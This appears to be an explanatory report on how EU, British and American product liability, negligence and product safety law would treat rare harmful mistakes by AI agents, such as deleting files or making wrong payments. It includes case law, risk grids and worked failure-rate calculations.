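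The maker's strongest point is that the Directive requires a defective product, not just a bad outcome. But calling every agent defective would be less alarming than it sounds, because a maker can be liable for a product and still sell it. If a fifth of the 50,000 deletions affected people without backups, and each of them had a valid claim for €500, the maker would pay €5 million a year, or €5 per customer. (These figures are invented.) It could raise the price slightly to cover this, or add an undo period if that was cheaper.

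The customer would probably win in the EU with a request this clear. The case would be harder if the customer had asked the agent to "clear out anything I don't need", since the deletion might then be a poor interpretation of a vague request rather than an obvious malfunction. The customer would then have to show that the agent fell short of the safety the public is entitled to expect, so the failure rate would matter more.

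The same customer would have a much weaker claim in Britain. An agent supplied through the cloud may not count as a product under the 1987 Act, and the Act does not provide compensation for deleted data. If the customer got past both obstacles, they would still have to prove under *Hastings* that the agent was less safe than the alternatives.

That proof takes a lot of data. Suppose the alternative permanently loses files once in a million actions, a tenth as often as the agent. Over 500,000 logged actions, an agent as safe as the alternative would cause 0.5 deletions on average, and the actual agent would cause five. If failures are independent, the chance of three or more deletions is about 1.4% for the safer agent and about 88% for the actual one, so that many actions could be convincing evidence. One customer would need 100 years to generate them, but the maker's logs from 100 customers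 would cover them in a year.

Under the EU's disclosure rule, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, and the maker may have to compile it into a usable form. If the maker fails to comply, the court presumes that the agent is defective.

An undo period would help the maker under almost any of these approaches. If the customer could restore the photos for free, there would usually be no material loss to compensate, and the maker would have a good answer to the criticism that it had ignored a cheap safeguard. The undo period could matter more than halving the failure rate to 1 in 200,000, which would still leave 25,000 customers a year with deleted files.

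### Proposals to change the law

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, is considering whether to update the 1987 Act. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) asked, among other things, whether the definition of "product" should include software. On 8 October 2026 the Commission opened a consultation, described in the Law Commission's *Product liability*, and provisionally answered yes. Its proposals would bring British law much closer to the new Directive:

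| Issue | New EU Directive | British law today | Law Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent supplied through the cloud | Covered | Uncertain | Covered |
| Destroyed private data | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Proof of a defect | Claimant, with several presumptions | Claimant | Claimant, with a presumption in cases of exceptional evidential difficulty |

The Commission also proposes a "clearer and more structured framework" for deciding what is defective. For rare failures, this could matter as much as including software, because a list of relevant factors might settle whether judges should take into account that a risk was unavoidable. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report is due late that year, so the law probably won't change soon.

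A separate group, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, has drafted a statement of how existing English law applies to harm caused by AI. The draft also covers how far the 1987 Act applies, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. The consultation on the draft ended in February 2026.

EU politicians disagree about whether the new Directive is enough. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including negligence. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in an October 2026 debate. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the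 withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green politician, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The new Directive already allows much the same claim against the maker of a defective agent that deletes a consumer's private photos. New liability rules would make more difference to a business that loses its customer database, or to someone whose agent buys the wrong thing, if lawmakers chose to cover those losses.

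## Negligence and American product liability

American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect, and a low failure rate is a much better defence against some than others. If an item leaves the factory with a flaw, the maker has to pay for the injuries it causes, however rare such flaws are. If the complaint is about the design, the injured person usually has to show that a safer design was practical. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about which rule fits an agent's mistake. An injured person can also sue for negligence by showing that someone failed to take reasonable care.

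### Three kinds of defect

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. The American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises it in Restatements, which influence state courts but don't bind them. InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, a set of extracts, reproduces the definitions in section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The agent examples below are hypothetical.

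| Type of defect | What makes the product defective | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | It departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care | A server loads a corrupted copy of the model |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe | The agent deletes files permanently instead of moving them to a recycle bin |
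| Instructions or warnings | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe | The maker doesn't tell users to back up linked folders |

The best-known argument for strict liability (liability without fault) comes from the California Supreme Court's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was loading a restaurant's refrigerator when a bottle exploded in her hand. The glass company tested about one bottle in 600 at more than nine times the normal pressure, and its engineer called the tests "pretty near" infallible. The jury awarded her $2,900, according to a later account of the same title.

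The majority upheld the award on the basis of negligence. Sound bottles don't ordinarily explode when people handle them carefully, so the jury could infer that the bottling company had been careless. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted to drop the requirement of negligence. He argued that an injury could ruin the victim, whereas the manufacturer could insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. He thought the public needed this protection "however intermittently such injuries may occur". California adopted Traynor's approach in 1963, and according to InDret every American jurisdiction has since accepted strict liability for manufacturing defects.

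Design claims are harder to win. *Constructing a Roof Before the Foundation Is Prepared*, a critique of the Restatement's design rule, calls it "a wish list from manufacturing America". Some states still use a version of the 1965 Restatement's test, under which a product is defective only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under that test, good whiskey is not defective just because it makes people drunk, but whiskey contaminated with fusel oil is. An agent maker could argue that everyone knows agents make occasional mistakes, just as everyone knows whiskey is intoxicating. The argument would be weaker in Europe, where the test is what the public is entitled to expect.

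### A bad bottle or a shared design

Suppose an agent wipes a customer's disk when asked to rename a photo. The customer can argue that this is a manufacturing defect, because no maker intends such a command. The model produced one bad command among millions of sound ones, much as a bottling plant might produce one bottle in millions that explodes. Traynor's reasons also seem to apply, since the maker, unlike the customer, can spread the loss.

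The maker can reply that it sold an agent, not a single command. It can also argue, as it would in Europe, that every copy is the same. Under the Restatement, courts judge a product as it was when sold, so the agent's small tendency to fail, including the random draw that sometimes selects a bad command, is part of the design.

The maker has the better argument under the Restatement. If "intended design" meant the results the designer hoped for, almost every dangerous design would be a manufacturing defect, since car designers, for example, don't intend fuel tanks to catch fire. The customer's argument would be stronger if the agent departed from something specific, such as a written promise that it always asks before deleting. Breaking such a promise might also breach a warranty.

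The choice matters most to a maker whose agent is already very reliable. If a million customers each used an agent for 5,000 actions a year, and one action in a million destroyed property worth $2,000, the agent would cause 5,000 losses a year, or $10 million in total. The table shows what the maker would owe if everyone affected made a claim, assuming that an undo period would cost $1 million a year and prevent 90% of the losses.

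| Situation | If each bad output is a manufacturing defect | If it is a matter of design |
|---|---|---|
| No practical way to prevent the losses exists | $10 million | Nothing |
| The maker could have added the undo period but didn't | $10 million | About $9 million |
| The maker added the undo period | $1 million | Nothing |

Under either rule, the maker saves money by adding the undo period. The rules differ mainly in who bears the remaining losses. Strict liability would cost this maker at most $10 per customer, but would give it a reason to look for safeguards that nobody has thought of yet. The maker has less reason to do so under the design rule, because a claimant usually has to identify a practical alternative.

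### Failures that nobody can explain

Section 3 of the Restatement, often called the malfunction doctrine, lets a court infer that a product was defective without evidence of the specific defect. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes. For example, if the brakes of a new car fail on its first drive, the driver does not have to prove whether the design or the manufacturing was at fault.

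This could help the customer with the wiped disk, but only if sound agents seldom wipe disks. Suppose 1% of installations have a hidden fault that makes them fail once in 1,000 actions. If the others fail once in a million actions, a failure has about a 91% chance of coming from a faulty installation. If the others fail once in 10,000 actions, that chance falls to about 9%. A single failure would therefore be better evidence of a defect if agents in general became more reliable.

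*Bookout v. Toyota* shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer liable for a software failure without physical proof that it occurred. In 2007 Jean Bookout's Camry sped up as she left an Oklahoma highway, and the crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota blamed driver error. Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined Toyota's source code, testified that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop one of the car's programs and leave the throttle open. Nobody could prove from the wreck that this had happened, and NASA engineers had earlier found no electronic cause for such incidents. The jury still awarded $3 million in October 2013, and the parties settled before it could decide on punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant.

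A jury verdict doesn't bind other courts, but the case suggests that arguing the claimant can't identify the faulty line of code may be a poor defence when the claimant has other evidence of a malfunction. An agent's log would often record which command it issued, though not why.

### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit proposed a simple test for whether someone had been careless. A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and began to leak. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

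Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the resulting loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

He didn't put numbers into the formula. The court held that the barge should have had an attendant aboard during working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse, and it reduced the owner's compensation.

Rearranging the formula gives a ceiling on the failure rate of an agent that acts without a given safeguard:

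P = B / L

Suppose asking the user to confirm a payment costs 2 cents in time and attention and would prevent a $2,000 loss. The break-even probability is 0.02 / 2,000, or 1 in 100,000. If mistaken payments are more common than that, leaving out the confirmation step is negligent under the formula. This ceiling is this report's own calculation and doesn't come from any statute or court ruling.

The imaginary office agent fails once in 10,000 actions, so its expected loss would be 20 cents per payment, ten times the cost of asking. If it failed once in a million actions, the expected loss would be 0.2 cents, and asking every time would waste money.

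The ceiling depends heavily on how long confirmation takes and how many mistakes it catches. At $20 an hour, 2 cents pays for only 3.6 seconds of a user's time. If checking a payment properly takes ten seconds, it costs 5.6 cents and the ceiling rises to about 1 in 36,000. If users also miss half the mistakes, each confirmation prevents half as much harm and the ceiling rises to about 1 in 18,000. A slow or unreliable safeguard therefore justifies a higher failure rate without it, which is a good reason to compare several safeguards, not only the one the maker rejected.

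An average failure rate can also be misleading. Economists today usually compare the cost of each additional precaution with the additional harm it would prevent, though Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test was somewhat different. Suppose that half the failures of the one-in-a-million agent come from the one action in 1,000 that involves linked folders. The agent then fails on 1 in 2,000 of those actions, so each has an expected loss of $1. Asking for confirmation only before those actions would easily be worth 2 cents each time, even though the agent's average failure rate is a tenth of the ceiling.

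A maker that fails this test is liable only if the claimant also shows that the maker owed them a duty of care and that the missing precaution caused the loss. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as a payment to the wrong person, and leave them to contract law. Product liability has a similar limit. Section 1 of the Restatement, as quoted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, covers harm to "persons or property", and it is unclear whether deleted data always counts as property.

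### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows P accurately for a rare failure, which makes the formula less precise but doesn't make the precaution unnecessary. If a maker thinks there is a 90% chance that its agent fails once in a million actions and a 10% chance that it fails once in 5,000, the average probability is about 1 in 48,000. That is above the ceiling, although the maker's best guess is far below it. Uncertainty about the failure rate can therefore be a reason for the maker to keep the agent asking for confirmation until better evidence is available.

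Companies can also underestimate L. In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer, calculated for General Motors that preventing fatal fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car, valuing each death at $200,000. In a later lawsuit over a burned Chevrolet Malibu, the victims said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Viscusi (2015) recalculates the benefit in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* using $7 million per life, an estimate based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. The benefit is then $77 per car, so moving the tank would have been clearly worthwhile.

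An agent maker could make the same kind of mistake by counting only the money in a wrong payment and not the hours spent recovering it, the missed rent or the distress. If the full loss were $20,000, the ceiling would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

A user who turns off confirmations may accept the risk to save time, but a third party, such as a client whose medical records the agent emails to a stranger, has not accepted it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, treats voluntary reliance on an agent separately from the liability of developers and deployers to others. The Hand formula includes the client's loss, but under it users may impose a risk on others whenever the total saving exceeds the expected loss. Suppose the $10 million of yearly losses in the earlier example all fell on outsiders. Confirming all five billion actions would cost users $100 million, so skipping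 confirmation would be reasonable, and the outsiders could receive nothing in negligence. Under strict liability, users could still save the time, but the maker would have to compensate the outsiders.

### Whether writing down a failure rate raises liability

A maker that sets a ceiling on failure rates admits that some failures will remain. Company lawyers may worry about how a jury would react to that admission, often with the Ford Pinto in mind.

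*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), decided by the California Court of Appeal, arose from a crash in which a car hit a stalled Pinto from behind on a freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. Ford's crash tests had already shown that an impact at 21 miles per hour could puncture the fuel tank. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour, roughly the speed of this crash or slightly above. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, but the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

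Ford's best-known calculation compared $137.5 million in costs with $49.6 million in benefits, valuing each death at $200,000. Viscusi points out that it concerned fires after rollovers, not rear impacts, and that Ford had prepared it in response to a proposed regulation. The California Court of Appeal describes evidence that Ford's managers knew about the crash tests and the cheap remedies and went ahead to save money. The jury therefore had good reason to punish Ford, whether or not anyone there had assigned a dollar value to a life.

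Viscusi tried to isolate the effect of the calculation in two experiments on people eligible for jury service, 489 in the first and 206 in the second. Each group read a different version of a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. A safer design would have cost $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten deaths. Participants decided whether to award punitive damages and how much.

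| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the amount courts had awarded | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
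| Analysis, plus an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The third company had followed the regulator's method. It valued the ten lives at $3 million each, and the $30 million total was less than the $40 million cost, so its decision was reasonable under the Hand formula. It still faced the largest median award. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million figure gave jurors a starting point that they felt they had to exceed. In *Corporate risk analysis*, his report on the first experiment, he argues that liability should depend on the safety decision and not on whether the company analysed it.

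Real trials could turn out differently. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the result unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticised a related set of mock-jury experiments reported in a book that Viscusi co-wrote. Exxon, which was fighting a large punitive award at the time, had paid for much of that research. Vidmar objected that the cases were very short, left out the defendant's arguments and gave jurors information that mostly favoured the claimant. He also noted that Florida's state courts averaged only about 23 punitive awards a year from 1989 to 1998, slightly over 7% of them in product liability cases.

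These are good reasons not to use the dollar amounts as forecasts, but weaker reasons to dismiss the comparison between groups, since all the groups in the first experiment read broadly the same case. Viscusi's related study, *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that jurors applied negligence rules particularly badly when a large loss was unlikely, and that judges made fewer errors. Many serious agent failures would involve large but unlikely losses.

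The experiments suggest that putting a price on deaths can increase an award. They don't show that recording a failure rate has the same effect, because no group read about a company that had recorded a rate without pricing the harm. But 85% of participants wanted to punish even the company that had done no analysis. An agent maker would probably be safest with a record showing that it measured failures, considered alternatives and adopted the safeguards worth their cost. A record that it found a cheap safeguard and left it out would be much more damaging.

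Viscusi proposes to protect companies that use the government's methods and values to analyze whether a safety measure is worth its cost. If the analysis showed that the measure wasn't, the company could present the analysis in court, but the claimant couldn't introduce it separately. A company that rejected a worthwhile measure would get no protection.

### American cases and bills on AI

American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. Section 19 of the Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but lets courts include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way.

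The leading ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design and not the ideas expressed in its messages. The judge only allowed the case to proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so Colligan Law, a law firm, goes too far in citing it as an example of courts' willingness to hold AI developers directly liable. The distinction between design and ideas should still favour people harmed by agents, because actions such as deleting a folder don't express ideas.

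Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for different age groups. The alleged harms come from conversations in which ChatGPT, for example, encouraged delusions or gave dangerous medical advice, so the cases may do little to settle how reliable an agent's actions must be.

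Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify them as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. A newer discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It could help the client whose records an agent emails to a stranger. Most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Any bill Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

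### Negligence and AI in English law

In England, negligence matters more for agents because the Consumer Protection Act probably doesn't cover software supplied on its own. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of its statement, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It changed little from the draft, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The statement isn't binding, but few courts have yet dealt with cases of AI harm.

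The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies that supply and use AI, and negligence to matter mainly where no contract applies. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A maker that has measured a one-in-a-million deletion rate would struggle to argue that deletions were unforeseeable.

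The claimant would still have to show a lack of reasonable care, and English courts have long accepted that some foreseeable risks are too small to require action. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball injured a woman outside a ground that balls had left about six times in 30 years. The House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. An agent maker could rely on that case if prevention would be expensive, but judges in later cases have been less forgiving of people who ignored a small risk they could easily have removed.

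The company that builds an agent for a particular task is more likely to be sued than the company behind its general-purpose model. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that a model developer may be unable to foresee a particular use, whereas a maker of specialised software may know which errors its users will struggle to spot. Sending updates to fix known dangers could make it easier to show that the software maker had accepted a duty of care, but the law firm notes that withholding a fix could itself be careless and would leave more people exposed to harm.

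A court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour if a company's failure to keep a log makes it impossible to establish what happened. The user's conduct can reduce the compensation. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* cites the Taskforce's examples of a user who ignores instructions or fails to step in when errors first appear.

Replacing an employee with an agent can make a claim harder to win. If a clerk carelessly sends a client's documents to the wrong person, the employer is normally liable even if it trained and supervised the clerk well. But an AI system has no legal personality, so it has no liability for an employer to take on, as Bishop, Richards-Gaskin and colleagues (2026) explain in their commentary on the draft. If an agent makes the same mistake, the client generally has to show that a person or company was careless in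 building, choosing or supervising it. There are exceptions for duties an organisation can't delegate. A hospital, for example, could be liable to a patient for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

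## How product safety regulators decide that a failure is too frequent

Product safety regulators decide whether the failures of a product still on sale or in people's homes justify a warning, a repair or a recall, whereas courts usually consider an injury that has already happened. EU authorities use a grid that combines the severity of an injury with its probability. Under American vehicle law, the test is whether a part has failed a "significant" number of times, but the law sets no figure. The EU's AI Act also sets no figure and leaves much of the judgement to the company that supplies the system.

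### The Safety Gate grid

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has applied since 13 December 2024. It allows companies to sell consumers only safe products. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only "the minimum risks compatible with the product's use", and those risks must be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection.

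That definition contains no number, but national authorities need one when they find a dangerous product. They must report measures against a serious risk through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system, while reporting is mostly optional for lesser risks. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out how to assess the level of risk. Authorities describe the steps by which the product could hurt someone, estimate the probability of each step and multiply these probabilities to get the chance that the harm will occur during the product's foreseeable lifetime.

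The method comes from the European Commission's *Risk Assessment Guidelines for Consumer Products* (2019), which use a hammer with a weak head as an example:

1. The head breaks at some point in the hammer's life (1/10).
2. A piece hits the user (1/10).
3. It hits the user's head (1/3).
4. It hits an eye (1/20).

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/6,000

Losing the sight of one eye is level 3 on a four-level severity scale. The Commission's grid gives a risk level for each combination of severity and probability. The table below rearranges that grid to show which lifetime probabilities lead to each risk level.

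| Severity of harm | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: minor, needs first aid at most | Up to 1/100 | 1/100 to 1/2 | Above 1/2 | Never |
| 2: moderate, may need a hospital visit | Up to 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 to 1/100 | Above 1/100 |
| 3: severe, affects the person for over six months or permanently | Up to 1/100,000 | 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 | Above 1/1,000 |
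| 4: life-threatening, or over about 10% disability | Up to 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 to 1/100,000 | 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 | Above 1/10,000 |

The hammer is therefore a high risk. The risk would be serious if the head broke in more than 60% of hammers, and low if it broke in 0.6% or less. A possible death counts as low risk only in the lowest probability band, which is one in a million or less. HSE uses the same figure for a broadly acceptable risk of death, but per year rather than per product lifetime.

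These estimates are rough, so the Commission suggests moving an uncertain estimate up and down a level to see whether the risk rating changes. For the hammer, moving the probability up one band makes the risk serious, and moving it down one band makes it medium. In such cases, the Commission advises considering the higher level.

A low risk rating doesn't prove that a product is safe, and there is "no automatic link from risk to action". Authorities may act on a less than serious risk if very many people use the product, or if a simple change would prevent a very unlikely death. They can sometimes skip the calculation and presume a serious risk, for example when small parts come off a toy for children under three.

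The method also limits a scenario to five steps. Each extra step can add another probability estimate below 1, so without the limit an assessor could make almost any product look safe by describing the accident in enough detail.

For agents, a bigger weakness is that the product's rating depends only on its worst scenario. The Commission advises against adding scenarios together, because their combined probability is always lower than the sum and because assessors could raise the total endlessly by thinking of more scenarios. The first reason matters little for rare events. If a product had a thousand independent ways to kill someone, each with a lifetime probability of 1 in 2 million, each would be rated low risk, but the combined chance of death would be about 1 in 2,000, well inside the serious range. The second reason is better, since overlapping scenarios would count the same accident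 twice. Still, an agent could plausibly have a thousand ways to fail, and the grid could miss their combined risk. Medical device makers, by contrast, must weigh all the remaining risks together.

### Whether the Regulation covers an agent

The Regulation defines a product as "any item" that consumers are likely to use, and the definition doesn't mention software. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software*, the general view had been that software mattered only as part of a physical product. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) count apps, chatbots and other software as products, and apply the Regulation to the safety risks of low-risk AI products. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the inclusion of pure software questionable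 given the legislative process.

The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide. The maker of a cloud agent could also argue that it provides a service, which the Regulation excludes, although the Regulation does cover products that consumers use as part of a service.

For most agent failures this dispute makes little difference, because the Regulation protects health and safety, including mental health. A mistaken payment or a deleted folder of photos isn't normally a safety risk. The severity scale also describes other harms, but authorities use those descriptions only for products under EU laws that protect other interests, such as property.

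An agent that orders prescription medicine could injure someone, though. Suppose that it orders the wrong strength once in 10,000 orders, and that a customer places one order a month for three years. (These figures are invented.) The chance of at least one wrong order is about 36 in 10,000. If the pharmacy and the customer both miss the mistake one time in ten, and one missed mistake in 20 causes a severe injury, the probability for each customer is

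36/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1.8 × 10^-5

Each customer's chance of severe injury over three years is about 1 in 56,000, which is a medium risk. The risk would be low only if the agent ordered the wrong strength less than once in about 18,000 orders. The rating doesn't depend on the number of customers, although a million customers would suffer about 18 severe injuries in three years. Authorities consider the number of users only when they decide how to respond to the risk.

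An agent's lifetime is also unclear if its maker changes the underlying model every few months. A software update that substantially modifies the product and affects its safety should lead to a new risk assessment, according to the recitals to the European Union's Regulation.

Under the Regulation, the availability of a less risky product is not a ground for calling another one dangerous, so an agent with no undo period wouldn't be dangerous merely because a rival had one. In this respect the Regulation is easier on makers than the UK Supreme Court was in *Hastings*, which compared an artificial hip with the alternatives.

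The maker must analyse the risks before sale and act immediately if it has reason to believe the product is dangerous. It must also report any accident in which the product kills someone or seriously harms their health, however many units have worked perfectly.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act is stricter with systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 9, the company that supplies such a system (the provider) must manage the system's risks throughout its life. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". As with ISO 14971 for medical devices, the provider initially makes that judgement itself. It must reduce risks in much the same order as a medical device maker, starting with the design as far as technically feasible. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance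 and suited to the system's purpose.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare in the instructions for use what that level is and how it measures accuracy. Neither article sets a minimum.

A declared accuracy may not show the failures that matter most. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 job applications, of which 100 come from suitable candidates, and makes 50 mistakes. Its accuracy is 95% whether it wrongly accepts 50 unsuitable candidates or rejects half of the suitable ones.

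Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the details. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them in a joint committee at the Commission's request, on subjects including risk management, accuracy and robustness. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the requirements it covers. A general standard can hardly set one error rate for both exam scoring and robotic surgery, so these standards will probably provide more guidance on how to choose and test a threshold than on what it should be.

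Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards were late. The AI Omnibus, an amending law adopted in 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It moved the date to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as toys.

A general consumer agent falls outside the high-risk class if its intended purpose isn't one of the listed uses and it isn't a safety component of a regulated product. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit as examples of high-risk uses. Booking flights, tidying folders and paying household bills are not among the listed uses. The same agent could become high-risk if its maker sold it for screening job applicants, and an employer that repurposed it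 for screening could take on the provider's duties. Otherwise Articles 9 and 15 don't apply to it, even if one mistake could empty its user's bank account.

### Significant numbers of vehicle failures

American vehicle law relies more on what has happened on the road. The leading ruling is *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as *Wheels*, from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. General Motors (GM) had fitted 810,000 wheels of one type to about 200,000 pickup trucks, and some of the wheels broke suddenly. The government had statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures. Its statistician projected that it could have documented 1,503 failures, or about one for every 540 wheels, by contacting every owner known to have had one.

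The appeals court held that a vehicle is defective if a "significant number of failures" occur in normal operation. Normal operation includes overloading and poor maintenance that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but failures from ordinary age and wear don't count. The court disagreed with both GM, which had argued that owners overloaded their trucks, and the trial judge, who had ruled that the cause of the failures didn't matter.

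A "significant" number of failures means more than a trivial number, and it need not be a substantial percentage of the parts sold. Whether a number is significant depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety. The government doesn't have to explain the failures, but the manufacturer can defend itself by proving that they resulted from gross abuse it couldn't have foreseen. The court sent the case back because some of the owners' statements described heavily overloaded trucks.

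To order a recall, the government must also show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk. In later cases, the courts accepted very small numbers of expected injuries as enough to show this when the failure itself was dangerous.

The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*, concerned a steering part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. When the part broke, the driver lost control. GM had sold six times as many replacement parts for these cars as for cars from neighbouring years. GM's expert predicted that the roughly 40,000 cars still in use would cause one incapacitating injury and one lesser injury, with less than a 1% chance of any deaths. The government disputed the expert's data and methods, but the majority ruled against GM without relying on any forecast of injuries. It was enough that the part failed unusually often, had failed while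 people were driving, and left them unable to steer.

On the expert's figures, the chance of a death was below 1 in 4 million per car, which EU authorities would rate as a low risk. One incapacitating injury among 40,000 cars would be a medium risk if the injury lasted more than six months, or a high risk if it left a disability of more than about 10%. The American court was therefore at least as strict as the EU grid, even if GM's forecast was right.

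Judge Leventhal, who had written the *Wheels* opinion, partly dissented because he wanted a new trial. He distinguished a systematic defect in a whole class of cars from isolated "lemons", which could not be eliminated completely without making cars prohibitively expensive. An agent's failures look more like a systematic defect, since every copy runs the same model. The maker could reply that occasional mistakes are an ordinary part of using any agent, just as occasional lemons are an ordinary part of buying cars.

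In another 1977 case, about carburettors that could leak petrol and start engine fires, the D.C. Circuit again applied what it called a "commonsense" approach and considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonable. NHTSA (2016), the federal vehicle safety regulator, quotes this passage in a bulletin. It concludes that some defects, such as those that start a fire, make the driver lose control or disable a critical part, are safety-related however few injuries they are likely to cause.

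The bulletin is even stricter about software. If NHTSA knows what causes a hazard, it considers the software defective whether or not the software has ever failed in use. A similar rule for agents would let a regulator act as soon as researchers found an ordinary request that reliably made an agent delete the wrong files.

The government can still lose if it doesn't show that the problem affects the whole class. It failed to show this in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, a 1988 D.C. Circuit ruling about the brakes of GM's 1980 X-cars. NHTSA cites the case for the principle that whether a vehicle is defective may depend on how its failure rate compares with those of similar vehicles. An agent maker could defend itself with the same comparison, but only if its rivals' failure rates were known.

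### When one incident is enough

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most other consumer products in the United States. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act sets a low threshold for reporting problems to the agency. A company must report within 24 hours once its information reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that isn't sure whether it must report normally has ten working days to investigate.

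Under the CPSC's rules, a defect can present a substantial hazard even if nobody has been hurt. One defective product can be enough if the possible injury is serious or likely, although a few defective products that are very unlikely to hurt anyone usually aren't. A separate provision requires a report when at least three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same model end in a settlement or a win for the claimant within a set two-year period.

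This low threshold is reasonable because a report only starts the CPSC's inquiry, and the company can deny in the report that its product is defective. If companies waited for enough failures to calculate a reliable rate, people could be injured in the meantime.

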